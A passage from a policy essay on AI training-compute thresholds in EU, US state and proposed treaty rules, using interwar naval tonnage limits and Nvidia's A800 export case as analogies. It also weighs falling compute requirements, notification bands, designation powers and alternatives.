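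It is hard to prove that a ship or model was kept below a limit on purpose. The Japanese minelayer *Itsukushima* came within 30 tons of the limit in clause (b) by coincidence. A developer might likewise train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations without trying to avoid a threshold. Better evidence of intent would be an internal document, or an unusual cluster of models that appeared just below a threshold only after the law took effect. But few developers publish their training compute, and errors in outsiders' estimates would make a cluster harder to detect.

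The available counts are weak evidence that developers are not staying below AI thresholds. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Developers had plainly not treated that number as a limit. But the European duties for such models began only in August 2025, so most of these developers had no legal reason to stay below it when they chose the size of their models. A count of models trained since then would be more informative, as would one for California's threshold of 10^26.

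### Whether training compute tracks danger

A developer who stays below a threshold weakens the rule only if a model below it can be dangerous. A ship's tonnage was somewhat related to its fighting power, because guns, engines and torpedoes add weight. A model's training compute is also related to how dangerous it is, but more loosely.

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues defend thresholds by arguing that training compute corresponds to performance, though performance sometimes leaps unexpectedly. They concede that training compute does not measure every risk or show precisely how harmful a model may be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that models for different kinds of data, such as text or images, use vastly different amounts of compute, and that training compute does not reflect how widely people use a model.

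Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than the company's earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was the more capable model. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI's focus on the later stages of training, which cover reasoning and other tasks, rather than on building a larger model from the start. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so GPT-5 looks like an exception to the trend of rising compute.

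Combining models causes a similar problem. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which researchers linked six openly available models so that each could use the others' answers. Together they outscored GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on a test of how well models follow instructions, though one benchmark is weak evidence of general ability. Each of the six had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and Harned found it unclear how the thresholds would apply to the combination.

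Ability also depends on the computing a model uses after training, which is called inference. A user can ask for many answers to the same problem and keep the best one. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 70-billion-parameter model that makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each uses:

2 × 70 billion × 10,000 × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP

That is about one seven-millionth of the European threshold. The attempts may turn a model that rarely solves a problem into a system that usually does, if someone can recognise a correct answer. Even if a law added this computing to the training total, the total would hardly change.

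### What a developer gives up by staying below

The 600-ton limit forced designers to choose between weapons, speed and stability, and Japan eventually needed 840 tons for the Ōtori class. Welding and lighter engines saved some weight, but a gun of a given size could not be made much lighter from one year to the next.

The compute needed for a given AI ability falls quickly. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) draws on their work to argue that such progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. A tenfold reduction takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months at the central estimate, with a plausible range of 17 months to almost four years.

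At that rate, performance that first needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 a little over two years later. If warship design had improved as fast, Japan could have fitted the Ōtori boats' speed and weapons into 600 tons after about four months.

More recent papers agree that compute requirements are falling but do not settle on a rate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this fall as the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation. It also reports that fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the main training, so a developer who starts from an existing model can change its behaviour with very little compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give an architectural example, Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If the same saving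 applied to Llama 3.1 405B, its training compute would fall from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 6 × 10^24, below the European threshold. The Griffin models were far smaller than Llama, however, and the saving may not hold at that scale.

Staying below a threshold still puts a company at a disadvantage, because its competitors benefit from the same improvements. If one company stops at 10^25 while another goes on to 10^26, the first may be two years behind, which is a long time for a company trying to sell the best model. The delay matters much less to someone who wants a particular dangerous ability and doesn't care whether better models exist. A criminal group looking for flaws in old software needs only a model that can find them, even if that model is two years behind.

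So the naval comparison understates the danger of abilities that take less compute to reach over time, and overstates the temptation for leading companies to stay below the threshold. A 600-ton boat was permanently worse than a 1,500-ton destroyer, but a model trained with 10^25 operations may be better than every model from three years earlier, even though it is worse than larger models of its time.

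### What a developer gains by staying below

Japan's quota made destroyer tonnage scarce, so each ton that a torpedo boat did not use was available for another ship. The main AI laws create no such scarcity, because a developer that crosses a threshold takes on duties but can still train and sell as many models as it likes.

The largest companies would probably save little by staying below the thresholds, because they already test their models for dangers and publish safety frameworks. Harned quotes an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a training run of 10^25 operations would cost $7 million to $10 million and one of 10^26 would cost $70 million to $100 million. A company willing to spend the larger sum to compete for customers has little reason to give up performance to avoid writing reports.

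A small company is more likely to stay below the threshold deliberately, especially in Europe, where the heaviest duties do not depend on revenue as they do in California and New York. A company with $10 million to spend on a training run could cross 10^25 and face the same tests, incident reports and security measures as a company a thousand times its size. It might well stop at 9 × 10^24, since a model trained with about 10 per cent less compute would be only slightly worse. It could also cross the threshold and contest the presumption, but it might lose.

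Chips were different because Nvidia could lose the sale if a chip exceeded the threshold. The agency intended to refuse most licence applications for China, so a redesigned chip was the only practical way to keep serving customers there. Nvidia's position was closer to Japan's than to an AI developer's, which is a reason for caution in using the A800 to predict what developers will do.

Some AI rules do prohibit activity above a threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a US Treasury rule, in force since January 2025, that prohibits certain American investments in Chinese companies involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. The limit is 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A Chinese developer that wanted American investors would have a financial reason to stay just below the limit. The developer could not do this unnoticed, because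 certain investments also require notification when the system has used more than 10^23 operations.

Several proposed treaties would go further. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that specify thresholds would all prohibit training above a set amount of compute, which is 10^24 operations in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. Training Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, would have been illegal under the two lower limits. Such a limit gives every developer that wants a stronger model, large or small, a reason to look for efficient methods, loopholes and exemptions.

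Even these prohibitions would differ from the naval quota, because they limit each training run rather than a country's total. A permitted model would not use up an allowance that could have gone to another. The prohibitions are more like the Washington Treaty's 10,000-ton limit on individual cruisers. Navies responded to that limit by building cruisers up to it, and Japan secretly exceeded it.

### What regulators can see below the line

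The 1930 treaty excluded exempt vessels from both the quotas and the exchange of information, a gap that the 1936 treaty largely closed.

Current AI rules differ in what they require of models below their thresholds. In the European Union, developers of most general-purpose models below 10^25 training operations still have to document them. The frontier laws in California and New York impose no comparable duties below 10^26, so a developer there can train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, nine times the European threshold, without filing anything under those laws.

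*Beyond Training* finds that no existing regime with a training-compute threshold attaches an obligation to the computing used for inference after training. A company could therefore run a modest model on an enormous number of chips without the amount of computing triggering a report.

A released model is in one respect easier to examine than a foreign warship, because anyone with access can test what it does, even if nobody outside the company knows how much compute went into it. Foreign observers of *Chidori*, by contrast, could photograph its guns but could not measure its stability. Outsiders cannot test models that a company keeps for internal use, so the regulator depends on what the company discloses.

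Data centre operators could provide a second source. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that companies which monitor or run computing facilities may be able to verify training compute. This works best while training needs large clusters of chips in one place. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a training threshold is effective only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and any model that a developer can train below the threshold remains non-dangerous. Training spread over many small sites would undermine the first condition.

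One of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* shows the scale of the problem. It would regulate clusters of more than about 16 H100 chips and prohibit training above 10^24 operations. With each chip running at half its peak speed, one cluster of 16 would need about four years to reach that total:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 989 trillion × 0.5) ≈ 126 million seconds

Twelve such clusters could do it in four months if they worked together without losing speed, but they would lose some because connections between sites are slower than those inside a data centre. *The Closing Window* suggests a memory limit for unmonitored clusters, a lower cap on their size, or help from internet providers in spotting suspicious data traffic. A lower cap would bring more ordinary computing under surveillance, and capable adversaries might disguise the traffic.

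The 2023 chip rule took the simplest approach. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced that exporters would have to notify the agency of certain chips "just below the restricted threshold". The government then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. With a similar notification band for models, say from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, regulators could see whether developers were keeping models just below the threshold. The band would need no new way to measure compute, though developers could also stay below its lower limit.

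### Proposals for better thresholds

Some proposals would add other tests to compute thresholds. Pistillo and colleagues want a threshold to trigger further scrutiny, such as evaluations of what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* likewise concludes that compute thresholds, if used at all, may work best as a first screen that takes little effort. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

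Their objection is strongest against vague criteria. The 2023 chip rule mostly combined numbers that a designer could calculate in advance. Its one looser criterion was whether a company had "designed or marketed" a chip for data centres. How a rule combines its criteria matters at least as much as how clear they are. If duties apply only to models that meet every criterion, a developer can avoid them by staying outside just one, as Nvidia did with the transfer rate. A compute filter followed by an evaluation has the same weakness, since a dangerous model that stays below the filter never reaches the evaluation.

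Another approach is to regulate developers instead of individual models, so that a company could not escape its duties by making one model slightly smaller. The revenue tests in California and New York already do this in part, but only for companies that have also crossed the compute threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers generic developer-level thresholds undesirable in present conditions. Thresholds based on company size could miss a small company that trains a dangerous model and cover a large one that trains nothing of concern. Spending on AI research would be a better guide than revenue, but companies would have some choice over which costs to count.

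Regular revision of compute thresholds has wide support, but proposals differ on whether the number should rise or fall. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 that rises over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* discusses the decline in the compute needed for dangerous abilities, which implies a lower number. The two approaches quickly produce very different thresholds. If compute requirements halve every eight months, a threshold of 10^25 set in June 2024 would have had to fall to about 1.25 × 10^24 by June 2026 to cover the same level of ability. Raising it to 10^26 to follow the frontier would have made it 80 times higher than that.

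A revision schedule cannot settle this, because lawmakers must first decide whether to regulate the most advanced models or every model above a fixed level of danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let regulators change the threshold quickly and calibrate it with capability tests. It acknowledges that giving the task to an expert panel does not explain how the panel would choose. The tests also cannot cover every potential risk, which is the reason the paper gives for not using them as the main threshold.

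*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. This would have handled GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 more sensibly than a count of operations. But a developer cannot be sure before training where its model will rank, and a model that can help make a weapon does not become safer when a better one appears. The definition is intended for audits of leading companies, and it suits them better than it suits a rule meant to contain a particular danger.

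Lawmakers can also let an authority designate models that fall below a threshold. The European Commission has this power, and the American notification procedure gave officials a similar choice for chips. *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a "gray zone" for chips that meet the technical limits but defeat the purpose of the rule. Designation is the most direct answer to a model sized to avoid a threshold, because the developer gains nothing by staying just below it.

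The main objection is that companies cannot plan around an official's discretion. A developer that stayed below the published threshold may face new duties after it has spent its training budget. The authority also has to learn about the model and act before its abilities spread, which is especially hard when the model is openly released and anyone can copy it. Raimondo promised to respond the next day, but Nvidia had a year to sell the A800.
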